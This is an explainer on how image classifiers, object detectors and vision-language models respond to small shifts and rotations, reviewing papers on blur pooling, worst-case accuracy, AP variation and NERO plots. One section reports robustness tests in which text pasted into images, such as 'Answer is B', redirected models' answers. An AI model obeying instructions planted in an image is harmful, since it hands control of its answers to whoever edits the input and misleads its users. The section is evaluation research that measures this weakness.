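The standard way to prevent aliasing is to blur a signal before subsampling it. Zhang applied this to max pooling in 2019 by splitting the operation into two steps. The first takes the maximum at every position, and the second keeps every other result. Only the second step breaks equivariance, so Zhang added a blur before it.

In the example above, if the row wraps around at its end, the maximum at every position is 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1. The blur replaces each value with half of itself plus a quarter of each neighbor. Keeping every second value then gives 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 for the original row and 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75 for the shifted one. The values still differ, but both rows now add up to 3 instead of 2 and 4.

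On ImageNet, the strongest blur raised ResNet50's classification consistency by 2.1 percentage points, while doubling the number of layers raised it by only 0.6. Blurring also raised accuracy, by 0.7 to 0.9 points depending on the blur, which surprised Zhang because blurring discards information. Zhang also trained a VGG network with random shifts on the small pictures of CIFAR10, then tested it on randomly shifted pictures. There, the widest blur raised consistency from 96.6% to 98.8%, cutting disagreements between shifted copies by almost two thirds. But it lowered accuracy from 93.8% to 93.2%, so a comparison by accuracy alone would favor the less stable network.

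Blurring only partly solves the problem. Azulay and Weiss tested Zhang's blurred networks on small pictures against a black background and found that a one-pixel shift still changed the answer about 15% of the time. They explain this with a second small calculation. They blur a row of seven values, all 0 except for a single 1, with the weights 1, 4, 6, 4, 1, and then keep every second value. The result is 0, 4, 4, 0 or, if the 1 moves by one position, 1, 6, 1, 0. Both add up to 8, as the theory requires. But networks follow such steps with nonlinear operations, which can make the totals differ again. If the next operation sets every value below 5 to zero, the totals become 0 and 6.

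Other designs avoid the problem but have drawbacks. Azulay and Weiss trained a network without subsampling on CIFAR10, and it was perfectly invariant to shifts and about as accurate as an ordinary network, at roughly 80%. However, this approach takes too much computation to be practical for large pictures. *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks* (2020) introduced a subsampling method that gives perfect consistency without blur, but only for circular shifts, in which pixels that leave one side of the picture return on the other.

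### Average accuracy and worst-case accuracy

All these flip rates are averages over pictures. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, compared a network's average accuracy over many transformations with its strict accuracy, which is its accuracy when each picture gets the transformation that is worst for it. They rotated ImageNet pictures by up to 30° and shifted them by up to 24 pixels, about a tenth of the picture's width. To measure strict accuracy, they tried all 775 combinations of 31 angles and 25 shifts on each picture, and counted the picture as correct only if ResNet50 classified every version correctly.

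| Transformations | Random transformation | Worst transformation |
|---|---|---|
| Shifts only | 73.2% | 60.4% |
| Rotations only | 67.9% | 45.0% |
| Shifts and rotations | 63.4% | 31.4% |

Accuracy on the unchanged pictures was 76.0%. Random shifts therefore lowered accuracy by less than 3 points on average, but by about 16 points in the worst case. Some of this drop may come from the black edges that the transformations left.

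Strict accuracy fell from 63.4% with one random transformation to 47.8% with ten and 31.4% with the full grid. If each transformed picture had an independent 63.4% chance of being classified correctly, strict accuracy with ten transformations would have been about 1%. The errors were therefore heavily concentrated in some of the pictures. Within a picture, the angles that caused errors often formed several separate ranges, so testing only the largest rotations would miss some errors.

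Engstrom and colleagues then trained classifiers on transformed pictures in two ways, and the results look very different on average than in the worst case.

| Training | Unchanged pictures | Random transformation | Worst transformation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.0% | 63.4% | 31.4% |
| Random rotations and shifts added | 66.0% | 68.6% | 32.9% |
| Worst of ten random versions | 76.1% | 73.2% | 52.8% |

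Adding random rotations and shifts to the training pictures raised average accuracy by 5 points, but it hardly changed worst-case accuracy and lowered accuracy on unchanged pictures by 10 points. Training each time on whichever of ten random versions of a picture the network classified worst raised worst-case accuracy by 21 points without lowering accuracy on unchanged pictures, but training took about six times as long.

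They also tested voting, in which the network classifies several randomly transformed copies of a picture and returns the most common answer. For the standard network, this raised worst-case accuracy from 31.4% to 40.2% but lowered ordinary accuracy from 76.0% to 73.2%. Voting corrects an error only when the network classifies most of the copies correctly, and it can replace a correct answer with a wrong one.

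### Realistic shifts and much larger training sets

By 2024, some researchers expected that training on billions of pictures would produce invariance without special design. Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, tested this with OpenCLIP, which learned from two billion captioned pictures, and DINOv2, which learned from a large collection of unlabeled pictures. They compared these models with networks trained in the ordinary way on ImageNet, including ResNet50 and the newer ConvNeXt-L, and with AFC, a network designed to be exactly invariant to circular shifts.

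The shifts imitate a slight turn of the camera. The model receives a 224 × 224 window of a 256 × 256 picture. The window then moves by one pixel, so one column of pixels leaves the view and a new one enters on the other side. The test used 1,000 ImageNet pictures in which the main object stays inside every possible window.

Shifman and Weiss count two kinds of change when a picture shifts. The first is a change in the predicted label. The second is a change in which picture, among 1,300 others of the same class, is most similar to the shifted one. To find the most similar picture, they use the model's internal description of each picture, a list of numbers that other programs can also use, for example to search for similar pictures. They measure each kind of change for a random shift, which gives a flip rate, and for the worst shift of up to one pixel, which gives a vulnerability.

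| Model | Label, random shift | Label, worst shift | Most similar picture, random shift | Most similar picture, worst shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 5.5% | 13.6% | 24.0% | 53.7% |
| OpenCLIP | 5.6% | 14.6% | 18.0% | 43.0% |
| DINOv2 | 2.4% | 6.6% | 15.2% | 37.6% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 2.1% | 5.7% | 13.7% | 34.4% |
| AFC | 1.0% | 2.7% | 3.5% | 10.2% |

*Lost in Translation* reports in its abstract that a one-pixel shift significantly changes the representation of approximately 40% of test images. That figure refers to the last column, not to the share of labels that changed. It also depends on the search collection, because two near-identical photographs of golf balls can swap places after a tiny change in the representation. For a classifier's answers, the relevant figures for DINOv2 are 2.4% and 6.6%.

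DINOv2 changed its label about half as often as ResNet50, but this is weak evidence for the value of huge training sets. ConvNeXt-L was slightly more stable than DINOv2 after ordinary training on ImageNet, and OpenCLIP was no more stable than ResNet50. With larger shifts, the average and the worst case differ more. For shifts of up to nine pixels, DINOv2's flip rate was only 4.1%, but at least one shift changed the label on 15.8% of the pictures.

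DINOv2 is a vision transformer, a type of network that first cuts the picture into square patches and treats each patch as a unit. Because the patches do not overlap, this step resembles subsampling with a large stride, and a small shift changes which pixels fall into which patch. When Shifman and Weiss moved pictures sideways pixel by pixel, the probability that DINOv2 assigned to the correct label rose and fell repeatedly. They attribute this to the patches.

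Their remedy needs no retraining. A fixed formula scores every 140 × 140 crop of the 224 × 224 picture, and only the highest-scoring crop goes to the model. After a one-pixel shift, the same crop usually still exists, one pixel over, and still has the highest score, so the model receives exactly the same input and gives the same output. The formula does not need to find the object, and one of the two versions they tested simply compares each crop with a fixed pattern of random numbers.

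The guarantee comes from counting crops. A picture contains 85 × 85 crops of this size. Together, all its versions under shifts of up to one pixel contain 87 × 87 different crops, of which 83 × 83 appear in every version. If the highest score is equally likely to fall on any of these crops, the probability that all versions lead to the same crop is at least (83/87)², or about 91%. Actual stability is higher because a model often gives the same answer to two different crops. The guarantee weakens as shifts grow, falling to 42% for shifts of up to nine pixels.

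With this method, the worst one-pixel shift changed which picture DINOv2 ranked as most similar about 5% of the time instead of 37.6%, and changed its label just over 1% of the time. Accuracy drops because the method gives the model a smaller part of the picture. Shifman and Weiss summarize the drop as about 1%, but it varies by model. DINOv2 fell from 84.1% to 82.7% or 82.4%, depending on the scoring formula, while OpenCLIP lost between 1.6 and 3.6 points and two ConvNeXt networks lost between 4.5 and 5.4. For circular shifts, a version that lets crops wrap around the edges makes DINOv2 perfectly invariant and lowers accuracy by only about 0.2 points.

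### Vision-language models

Vision-language models take a picture and a question and answer in words. On a multiple-choice question they act much like classifiers, with the options in place of categories. Wani and colleagues tested them on SEEDBench, a set of such questions, and took the option with the highest probability as the model's answer. They applied circular horizontal shifts of 4 to 16 pixels in either direction.

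Shifting the image turned 694 of Qwen3-VL-2B's right answers wrong and 618 of its wrong answers right, which together make up 4.7% of the comparisons. The remaining flips, roughly a quarter of all flips, were from one wrong option to another. Shifts overturned 4.0% of the right answers and corrected 5.8% of the wrong ones, so right answers were somewhat more stable.

| Change to the picture | Flip rate | Vulnerability |
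|---|---|---|
| Shift | 6.2% | 16.8% |
| Rotation by 30° either way | 12.2% | 16.6% |
| Pasted text naming an answer | 19.2% | 23.9% |
| Pasted random text | 6.4% | 8.6% |
| Pasted empty box | 4.3% | 4.4% |

The 37.6% of pictures with at least one flip includes those flipped by pasted text that named an answer, such as "Answer is B", so it does not measure the effect of small movements. Following a written instruction inside a picture is a different weakness from being sensitive to a shift. Comparing the last three rows separates the effect of the words from the effect of covering part of the picture. An empty box flipped 4.3% of answers, and text that named an option flipped 19.2%.

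The pasted text also distorts the count of gains and losses. It always named an option the model had not chosen, so it could name the right answer only when the model's original answer was wrong. This helps explain why adding the text corrected 881 wrong answers and made 685 correct answers wrong. Rotation, which doesn't suggest an answer, corrected 262 and made 390 wrong.

### Stronger models and the effect of size

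*Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering* (Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya, 2025) applied the same range of circular shifts to stronger models. In one example, Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered "yes" when asked whether a picture contained two monarch butterflies, and "no" after the picture moved two pixels to the left. The answer changed because of a large change in the probability of "yes", not a small change between two nearly tied answers.

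The main test used NaturalBench, a set of two-choice questions about photographs. It covered the full set for the open models and the first 560 pictures for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

| Model | Flip rate, shifts | Vulnerability, shifts | Vulnerability, pasted text | Vulnerability, all changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 4% | 11% | 9% | 23% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 8% | 24% | 28% | 52% |
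| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 6% | 17% | 25% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 7% | 17% | 41% | 49% |
| GPT-4o | 8% | 19% | 92% | 93% |

GPT-4o's combined figure of 93% comes almost entirely from pasted text, which included phrases such as 'You must answer "I dont know"'. Its vulnerability to shifts was 19%, close to that of the much smaller Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

The averages also differ by type of question. On SEEDBench, shifts changed at least one of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answers on 31% of the pictures when the question involved counting objects or reading text, but on 14% when it was about the scene as a whole. This may be because counting and reading depend on small details, which a shift can move across the boundary between two patches, but Rosenfeld and colleagues did not test this explanation.

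Unstable answers were also less likely to be right. On NaturalBench, Qwen2.5-VL-7B correctly answered 78.7% of the questions overall and 88% of those where no change to the picture altered its answer. These stable cases made up 71% of the total, which implies an accuracy of about 56% on the rest, little better than guessing between two options. The unstable pictures differed considerably from model to model. Even between the two Qwen2.5-VL models, stability was only moderately correlated across pictures (0.35).

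The evidence on size is mixed. Qwen2.5-VL-7B was steadier than the 3B version under every kind of change that Rosenfeld and colleagues tried. Wani and colleagues found the opposite in three families of models:

| Smaller and larger model | Accuracy | Vulnerability, all changes |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL, 2B and 8B | 61.7% and 65.7% | 37.6% and 39.7% |
| LLaVA-OneVision, 0.5B and 7B | 33.0% and 55.9% | 19.9% and 25.5% |
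| Gemma-3, 4B and 12B | 47.0% and 53.0% | 47.1% and 67.1% |

These vulnerabilities again include pasted text, which larger models may be more likely to follow. But in the Gemma-3 results, shifts alone also affected more pictures for the larger model, 35.5% for the 12B model against 22.9% for the 4B model. The Gemma figures should be treated with some caution, because the published counts of right and wrong answers for the 4B model imply an accuracy of about 23%, not 47%. Qwen3-VL-32B had the highest vulnerability in its family, at 54.7%, but its accuracy was only 44.1%. Wani and colleagues link that low accuracy to their scoring method and do not rely on the model for their conclusion.

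The most stable model in this comparison, LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B, was also the least accurate, so its stability is not necessarily a strength. The two sets of experiments give no reason to expect larger models to be more stable, though they don't establish that larger models are consistently less stable.

They also cover only models from 2025 or earlier. Qiu, Meurer and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?*, tested the newer GPT-5.2, but on a different task. They showed models two pictures and asked whether rotating the first could produce the second. GPT-5.2 was right on 99.5% of pairs of photographs and on 75.6% of pairs of handwritten characters from 50 scripts. Larger open models generally did better than smaller ones from the same series. This task measures whether a model can recognize a rotation. A model could recognize every rotation and still answer a question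 about a picture differently once the picture is rotated. It could also give the same answer for both pictures without recognizing that one is a rotated copy of the other.

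## What happens to an object detector's boxes when the picture moves?

When a picture moves, a detector's boxes should move with it, and the rest of its output should stay the same. If we write each detection as (b, c, s), where b is a box, c is a class and s is a confidence, a shift of δ pixels should turn it into (b + δ, c, s), and no detection should appear or disappear. A real detector can get any part of this wrong independently of the others, and only some of these errors affect average precision (AP).

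### From a picture to a list of boxes

RetinaNet, a widely used detector from 2017, lays a regular grid of candidate boxes, called anchors, over the picture. For each anchor, the network predicts a confidence for every class and a correction that moves and resizes the anchor to fit the object. The finest grid has one position every 8 pixels in each direction. If an object moves by one pixel, the grid doesn't move, so the network has to change its correction by exactly one pixel. After a few more pixels, a different anchor fits the object best, and its prediction replaces the first anchor's.

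Several neighboring anchors usually respond to the same object, so most detectors of this kind end by removing duplicates, a step called non-maximum suppression. It keeps the box with the highest confidence, discards any box of the same class that overlaps it by more than a set IoU, and repeats with the remaining boxes. Small changes in confidence or overlap can change the output abruptly. Suppose two boxes around one car have confidences of 0.80 and 0.78 and an IoU of 0.51, and the limit is 0.5. The detector outputs only the first box. If a shift swaps the two confidences, the detector outputs the second box instead, and the reported position jumps. If the shift lowers the IoU to 0.49, the detector outputs both boxes. A true object can match only one detection, so the extra box counts as a false positive.

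Shifting a picture can also change the class a detector predicts. In *Shift Equivariance in Object Detection*, Manfredi and Wang (2020) show RetinaNet labeling the same animal as an elephant in one version of a photograph and as a cow in another version shifted by at most one pixel.

A detector's confidence can drop sharply when a clearly visible object moves slightly in the picture. *Mind the Pad* (Alsallakh, Kokhlikyan and colleagues, 2020) examines a traffic-light detector that gave a small light a high score in one frame of a road video and missed it in the next, after it had moved slightly up or down. The paper traces the failure to padding, the border of zeros that convolutional networks add around a feature map to preserve its size. The zeros produced lines of unusually strong or weak values in the deeper feature maps, in the same places whatever the picture showed. Along one band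 of the picture, these values pushed the detector toward predicting "background". A clearly visible light in this band scored 7%, but its score became high again when the researchers shifted the scene up or down. Padding with mirrored values instead of zeros removed the blind band, although the score still varied periodically with the positions of the anchors.

Comparing AP in different parts of the picture is a poor way to look for such position effects, because the objects near the edge are different objects, photographed differently. In *Zone Evaluation*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2023) found that the detector DETR had an AP of 45.7 in the central 4% of the picture area and 29.8 in the outermost ring. To separate position from these other differences, they cut out 14,976 objects from another collection, scaled them to one size and placed them in a three-by-three grid on a black background.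 The detector they tested, GFocal, did no better in the middle cell than elsewhere, but objects that had originally been near the center of a photograph were easier to detect wherever they were placed. A test of equivariance therefore has to move the same object. This experiment gives only an average over many objects in each cell, so it doesn't rule out blind spots like the one in the traffic-light detector.

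### Why AP cannot be split by image

Suppose a test set has two images with one object each, and shifting image 2 changes only the confidence of one false box.

| | Before the shift | After the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Image 1, correct box | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Image 2, correct box | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Image 2, false box | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| AP of image 1 alone | 1 | 1 |
| AP of image 2 alone | 1 | 1 |
| AP of both images together | 1 | 0.83 |

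The shift raises the false box from last to second in the ranking, between the two correct boxes. AP therefore falls from 1 to about 0.83, as in the earlier three-box example.

The false box in image 2 lowers the precision at which the detector finds the object in image 1, even though that object did not move. If the correct box in image 1 had a confidence of 0.8, the same change in image 2 would not have lowered the score. The effect of a shift in one image therefore depends on the confidences in all the others. Scoring each image separately and averaging the results misses the change, because the average is 1 both before and after the shift.

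AP can also stay the same despite changes that matter to a user, because it uses the confidences only to rank the boxes. If a shift of both images halved every confidence in the first column, AP would still be 1. But a program that displays only boxes with a confidence above 0.4 would show one box instead of three, and none for the object in image 1.

### The best and worst AP over one-pixel shifts

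Manfredi and Wang wanted a measure that covers false boxes and the accuracy of box positions, so they kept AP and measured how much it can change when every picture in the test set may shift slightly. They placed each picture on a slightly larger black background, as Azulay and Weiss had done for classifiers, so that no content left the frame. Shifts of up to M pixels right and up to M pixels down give (M + 1)² versions of each picture. For M = 1, the four versions are the original position, one pixel right, one pixel down, and both.

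The best AP is the highest score that any choice of one version per picture can give, and the worst AP is the lowest. Their measure, AP variation, is the difference:

ΔAP = AP_best − AP_worst.

Because AP ranks the detections from all pictures together, the best version of one picture depends on which versions of the others are in the set. An exhaustive search would have to try (M + 1)^(2N) combinations for N pictures. For the 5,000 pictures of the COCO validation set and a one-pixel shift, that is 2^10000, which has more than 3,000 digits.

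Manfredi and Wang used a greedy search instead, which improves one picture at a time:

1. Start with every picture in its original position.
2. Take the first picture, compute the AP of the whole dataset for each of its four versions while all other pictures stay fixed, and keep the version with the highest AP.
3. Do the same for every other picture in turn, keeping the choices already made.
4. Repeat the whole pass if necessary.

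To find the worst AP, the search keeps the version with the lowest score at each step. One pass over COCO takes 4 × 5,000 = 20,000 AP computations, and further passes changed the total difference by less than 1%. This greedy search can miss combinations that require changing two pictures at once, so the true range is at least as wide as the one it finds.

They applied this to RetinaNet, Faster R-CNN and CenterNet, using AP50 to choose the versions. Faster R-CNN first proposes regions that may contain objects and then classifies them. CenterNet predicts a map of likely object centers and places a box at each peak.

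| Detector | Unshifted AP50 | Worst AP50 | Best AP50 | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RetinaNet | 56.7 | 53.9 | 59.0 | 5.1 |
| Faster R-CNN | 59.0 | 55.7 | 62.1 | 6.4 |
| CenterNet | 53.0 | 49.2 | 57.3 | 8.1 |

The ranges for the main COCO score were narrower, at 2.2 to 3.4 points, but the search did not select versions to maximize or minimize that score.

CenterNet had the widest range even though it was the only one of the three detectors trained with random cropping. Manfredi and Wang conclude that augmentation is not enough to make a detector robust. The comparison is weak evidence for this because CenterNet also had a different underlying network and a simpler way of removing duplicate boxes.

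Boxes that fail to follow the picture probably explain only a small part of these ranges. Borji (2022), in *Sensitivity of Average Precision to Bounding Box Perturbations*, moved the boxes predicted by Mask R-CNN, a relative of Faster R-CNN, without changing their classes or confidences. Moving each box by one pixel in a random direction lowered AP50 by only about 1.5%, but the headline COCO score by 8.4%, and by 23.1% for small objects. The headline score fell further because it includes stricter IoU thresholds than the 0.5 used for AP50. For example, a box 10 pixels square that moves one pixel diagonally has an IoU of 81/119, or about 0.68, with its old position, which is above 0.5 but below most of the stricter thresholds.

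A one-pixel error in position therefore lowers AP50 only slightly, and most of the 5 to 8 points presumably come from changes in confidence, class or duplicate removal. This inference is indirect because Borji moved boxes at random, while the greedy search picks the most helpful or harmful version of each picture.

### What the range measures

Worst and best AP are the detection counterparts of strict and any-case accuracy. Suppose a detector produces no false boxes. Of 1,000 objects, it finds 550 in all four versions of their pictures, misses 400 in all four, and finds the other 50 in two versions out of four. Someone who knows the right answers can choose versions so that the detector finds as many as 600 objects or as few as 550, a range of 5 points. With randomly chosen versions, it would find about 575, and the total would vary little between draws because the gains and losses mostly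 cancel.

A range of 5 points can therefore occur even when the average hardly changes. In the example, the range equals the share of objects whose detection depends on the shift, but it doesn't predict the score a user would get. Manfredi and Wang did not report AP for random shifts, but they noted that the best and worst scores are roughly equally far from the unshifted score, which they regard as an average case.

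They also compared the ranges with the gaps between detectors. RetinaNet's best AP50 is 59.0, the same as Faster R-CNN's unshifted score. But RetinaNet reaches 59.0 only when someone uses the labels to pick a favorable version of each of 5,000 pictures, while Faster R-CNN's score involves no such selection. The ranges therefore do not show that ordinary camera movement would make RetinaNet score higher than Faster R-CNN.

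To study larger shifts, Manfredi and Wang tested RetinaNet on 100 randomly chosen pictures, on which its unshifted AP50 was 64.2.

| Maximum shift (pixels) | Versions per picture | Worst AP50 | Best AP50 | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 60.7 | 66.9 | 6.2 |
| 3 | 16 | 58.0 | 69.5 | 11.5 |
| 7 | 64 | 55.4 | 72.1 | 16.7 |
| 15 | 256 | 53.6 | 75.1 | 21.5 |

The large range of 21.5 points may partly reflect the number of versions tested, which grows with the distance. Each row has four times as many versions as the one before and adds about 5 points to the range. Adding versions can only widen the range, just as adding transformations can only lower strict accuracy. The experiment cannot separate this effect from any added difficulty of larger shifts, but testing the same number of versions at each distance would.

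A set of shifts that is best under one score can be worse than no shift under another. In the one-pixel test on these 100 pictures, the versions that gave the best AP50 had a headline COCO score of 43.4, slightly below the 43.8 for the unshifted pictures.

### Attempts to narrow the range

Blurring before subsampling, Zhang's remedy for classifiers, helps detectors somewhat. When Manfredi and Wang retrained Faster R-CNN with it, the AP50 range fell from 6.4 to 4.6 points, and AP50 itself was almost unchanged at 58.7. For RetinaNet, the range in the headline score fell from 2.2 to 1.4 points, but the score dropped from 36.5 to 35.2. Their AP50 result for RetinaNet is unclear because they report a range of 3.4 points, but their best and worst scores are 7.2 points apart.

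A coarse output grid was another possible cause, because a one-pixel movement can change which grid position is used to detect an object. CenterNet's grid has one position for every 4 pixels in each direction. Manfredi and Wang added layers that gave it a position for every pixel, but this narrowed the AP50 range only from 8.1 to 7.6 points and lowered the headline score by 1.2 points.

Photographers tend to put objects in the middle of the frame. A network trained on such pictures can use an object's position as a clue to its class, which would make it sensitive to shifts. Objects in aerial photographs aren't centered this way, so Manfredi and Wang also retrained the detectors on DOTA, a dataset of 2,806 large aerial images. The ranges were 4.8 points for RetinaNet and 5.8 for each of the other two. All three were lower than on COCO, but only CenterNet's was much lower, so photographers'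 habits are at most part of the explanation. The two datasets also differ in their classes and object sizes, which may also have affected the ranges.

### Neighboring video frames

Synthetic shifts on a black background are easy to control but rare in practice. In *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?*, Shankar, Dave and colleagues (2019) used changes that occur naturally between video frames. They picked one frame from each video and up to ten frames on either side, about 0.3 seconds in each direction. Four expert reviewers then removed frames with visible differences, such as strong motion or blur. In the collection used for detection, 1,109 chosen frames and 21,070 pairs of similar frames remained.

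They replaced each chosen frame with the similar frame on which the detector did worst, then computed AP over the whole set, averaged across classes. They also scored localization, a simpler task that requires the right box but ignores the class.

| Detector | Detection, chosen frame | Detection, worst frame | Localization, chosen frame | Localization, worst frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet50 | 62.8 | 48.8 | 76.6 | 64.2 |
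| Faster R-CNN, ResNet101 | 63.1 | 50.6 | 77.8 | 66.3 |
| R-FCN, ResNet101 | 79.4 | 63.7 | 80.9 | 70.3 |

The R-FCN scores come from an older subset of the videos and are not directly comparable with the others. Detection scores fell by 12.5 to 15.7 points and localization scores by 10.6 to 12.4, so changes in the predicted class explain only part of the loss, and only a small part for Faster R-CNN.

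Shankar and colleagues computed AP for each frame alone and chose the frame with the lowest score, which avoids the greedy search. As the two-image example shows, this can miss a frame whose false box outranks a correct box in another video, so a different choice of frames could lower the score further.

These drops are also worst cases, each taken from about 20 frames per video. Gu and colleagues tested classifiers only on frames a fixed distance away, and the best ones lost about 3% accuracy. On videos from the same source, Shankar and colleagues found that the best classifier lost 8% on the worst frames, and they attribute the gap mainly to their stricter measure. Neighboring frames also differ in lighting, blur and compression, so the drops reflect more than a failure of shift equivariance.

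The practical problem is flicker, in which a detection vanishes for a frame or two and then returns. *Albireo* (2026), a system for running detectors on small devices, keeps a recent high-confidence detection in its output for up to two consecutive frames in which the detector misses the object. In pilot tests, raising this limit to five or eight frames lowered accuracy because outdated boxes stayed on the screen.

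Flicker can be measured without labels by comparing detections in adjacent frames. *PTC-IoU* (2026) pairs boxes of the same class whose IoU is at least 0.5. For each pair, it takes the lower of the two confidences, and C is the sum of these. If S₁ and S₂ are the total confidences in the two frames, the persistence score is

C / (S₁ + S₂ − C).

Suppose a detector finds a car with confidence 0.9 and a pedestrian with confidence 0.6, and in the next frame finds only the car, with confidence 0.8. Then C is 0.8, S₁ is 1.5 and S₂ is 0.8, so the score is 0.8/1.5, or about 0.53. Identical detections would score 1. The score falls by the same amount whether the detector missed the pedestrian or the pedestrian walked out of view, and a false box that appears in every frame raises it. For detectors that predict boxes in three dimensions, *Towards Stable 3D Object Detection* (2024) scores the stability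 of confidence, position, size and heading separately before combining them, and the separate scores show what kind of change occurred.

### Detectors in 2025 and 2026

The detectors that Manfredi and Wang tested are now several generations old, and no one appears to have published a repeat of their one-pixel test on detectors from 2025 or 2026. Some recent work on small shifts is about classifiers instead. *Alias-Free ViT* (2025), for example, compares the worst-case accuracy of vision transformers under small camera-like movements, including shifts of a fraction of a pixel.

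The closest recent measurement moves one object within its scene. In *ContextShift*, Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar (2026) cut an object out of each of 1,355 COCO photographs, filled the hole with generated background and pasted the object back in four other positions, up to 40% of the picture's size away. They scored only the moved object and counted a miss when the detector gave no matching box with a confidence of at least 0.25.

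| Detector | AP50 after the move, relative to before | Change in missed objects |
|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 0.89 | +40.7% |
| RF-DETR | 0.93 | +12.0% |
| Deformable DETR | 0.93 | +8.9% |
| D-FINE | 0.95 | +20.7% |
| YOLO26M | 1.02 | −0.2% |

Misses rose by 16.4% on average when objects were cut out and pasted far from their original positions. The newer detectors, RF-DETR, D-FINE and YOLO26M, did better than Faster R-CNN. These results are weak evidence about one-pixel shifts, because such a large move puts the object in unfamiliar surroundings and the cutting and pasting may leave artifacts.

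D-FINE kept slightly more of its AP50 than RF-DETR, although D-FINE's misses rose by more. The two measures differed much more when Zlotnikov and colleagues replaced the whole background of single-object pictures. YOLO26M kept 93% of its AP50 while its misses rose by 159%. This can happen if misses were rare to begin with. For example, if misses rise from 5% to 13% of objects, they increase by 160%, but recall falls only from 95% to 87%.

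YOLO26M's change of −0.2% in the table is a net figure, so it may hide losses and gains that nearly cancel.

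## How can one inspect a single input across all its transformations?

Flip rates and worst-case scores reduce each orbit to a single number, so they don't show where in the orbit a model fails. In 2023, Zhao and colleagues proposed plotting an input's whole response profile, a method they call Non-Equivariance Revealed on Orbits (NERO). Their 2024 workshop version applies it to the same four tasks, with more emphasis on evaluation with little test data.

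### Individual curves behind a flat average

NERO builds on an older idea from statistics. A partial dependence plot, which Jerome Friedman introduced in 2001, shows how a model's average prediction changes when one feature of the input varies and the other features keep their observed values. Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, instead drew a separate curve for each data point and called the result an individual conditional expectation (ICE) plot. The partial dependence curve is the average of the ICE curves.

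They demonstrate the difference with 1,000 simulated data points from the formula

Y = 0.2X₁ − 5X₂ + 10X₂·1[X₃ ≥ 0] + noise,

where 1[X₃ ≥ 0] is 1 if X₃ is at least zero and 0 otherwise, and each X lies between −1 and 1. When X₃ is negative, Y falls by 5 for each unit of X₂. Otherwise it rises by 5. Each case covers about half of the data, so the two slopes cancel and the partial dependence plot for X₂ is almost flat. It wrongly suggests that X₂ has no effect, while the ICE plot shows one set of rising lines and one set of falling lines.

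The same thing happened with real data on Boston house prices. The average predicted price of a neighborhood hardly changed with the age of its homes. But the predictions tended to rise with age in neighborhoods with larger homes and to fall in those with smaller ones. Goldstein and colleagues made this visible by moving all the curves to a common starting point. From there, the curves spread apart by up to about 14% of the range of prices.

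When a transformation should not matter, the correct curve is a flat line, and any dip is a failure. An ICE plot can't show which curves are wrong, because nobody knows in advance how price should depend on age.

Some researchers drew similar plots for images before NERO. *Strike (with) a Pose* (2018) rotated and moved digital models of familiar objects, such as a fire truck, and mapped the positions in which the classifier Inception-v3 still recognized each one. A turn of only about 8° could cause a misclassification. *Quantifying Translation-Invariance in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) mapped how much a network's output changed at each shift, but averaged the maps over many examples of each class. *Towards Analyzing Semantic Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2019) moved a virtual camera around objects and also averaged its results, over ten objects per class. NERO provides both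 single-input and averaged plots and lets the user move between them.

### How to make a NERO plot

For one input x with true answer y, the procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a group of transformations and a way to lay them out on a page, such as rotations around a circle.
2. Apply each transformation g to x and run the model on the result, gx.
3. Apply the matching transformation to the true answer, and score the model's output f(gx) against gy.
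4. Plot the score at the position that belongs to g.

The score can be any standard one, such as confidence, IoU or squared error. Zhao and colleagues describe an equivariant model as one whose output equals the transformed truth, which gives a constant plot. The output equals the transformed truth only if the model is also right about the original input; an equivariant model that is wrong about it gives a constant plot at a poor score. A model can also give a constant plot without being equivariant. For example, if a detector's box is 5 pixels too far left at one shift and 5 pixels too far right at another, the IoU is the same at both.

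Zhao and colleagues first applied the method to MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. They trained two versions of a small convolutional network for the same total time, one on upright digits and the other on randomly rotated ones. The **individual plot** shows one image as a curve around a center point. The direction from the center gives the angle of rotation, and the distance gives the network's confidence in the correct digit. For an image of a 4, the network trained on rotated digits produced a nearly circular curve. The other network's curve extended far from the center only at small angles of rotation.

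The **detail view** shows the full output at one chosen angle, in this case a bar chart of the confidence in each of the ten digits. When Zhao and colleagues turned a 6 by 170°, the individual plot showed that the upright-trained network had almost no confidence in "6", and the bar chart showed that it answered "9" instead. (Whether a rotated 6 should still count as a 6 is a question about the labels.)

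The **aggregate plot** has the same layout but averages over many images. Zhao and colleagues used 50 images of each digit and plotted accuracy instead of confidence. For the upright-trained network, the curves mostly reflect the shapes of the digits, so high accuracy at 180° is not evidence that the network learned anything about rotation. A 1 turned by 180° still looks like an upright 1, but a 1 turned by 90° is a horizontal line, which was not in its training data. The curve for "1" therefore has two lobes, at 0° and 180°. The curve for "8" has the same two lobes, as does "5" to a lesser extent, and the curve for "0" is nearly a full circle.

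A **scatterplot** between the aggregate and individual plots shows one dot per image. If the evaluator tests every whole degree, a response profile is a list of 360 numbers, or a point in 360 dimensions. The program compresses these points into two dimensions, for example with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the profiles differ most. Images with similar profiles then tend to be close together. Each dot's color shows either the mean or the variance of the profile. A low mean with a low variance indicates that the network gets the image wrong at every angle, as with image D in the digit table. A high variance indicates that the image's score depends on the angle.

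Clicking on a dot brings up that image's plot, and dragging around the plot turns the digit and updates the network's answer. Two images that have the same problem at different angles may be far apart in the scatterplot. For example, if one has a dip at 90° and the other has an equally deep dip at 180°, their lists of numbers differ a great deal.

### A dark spot in a detector's plot

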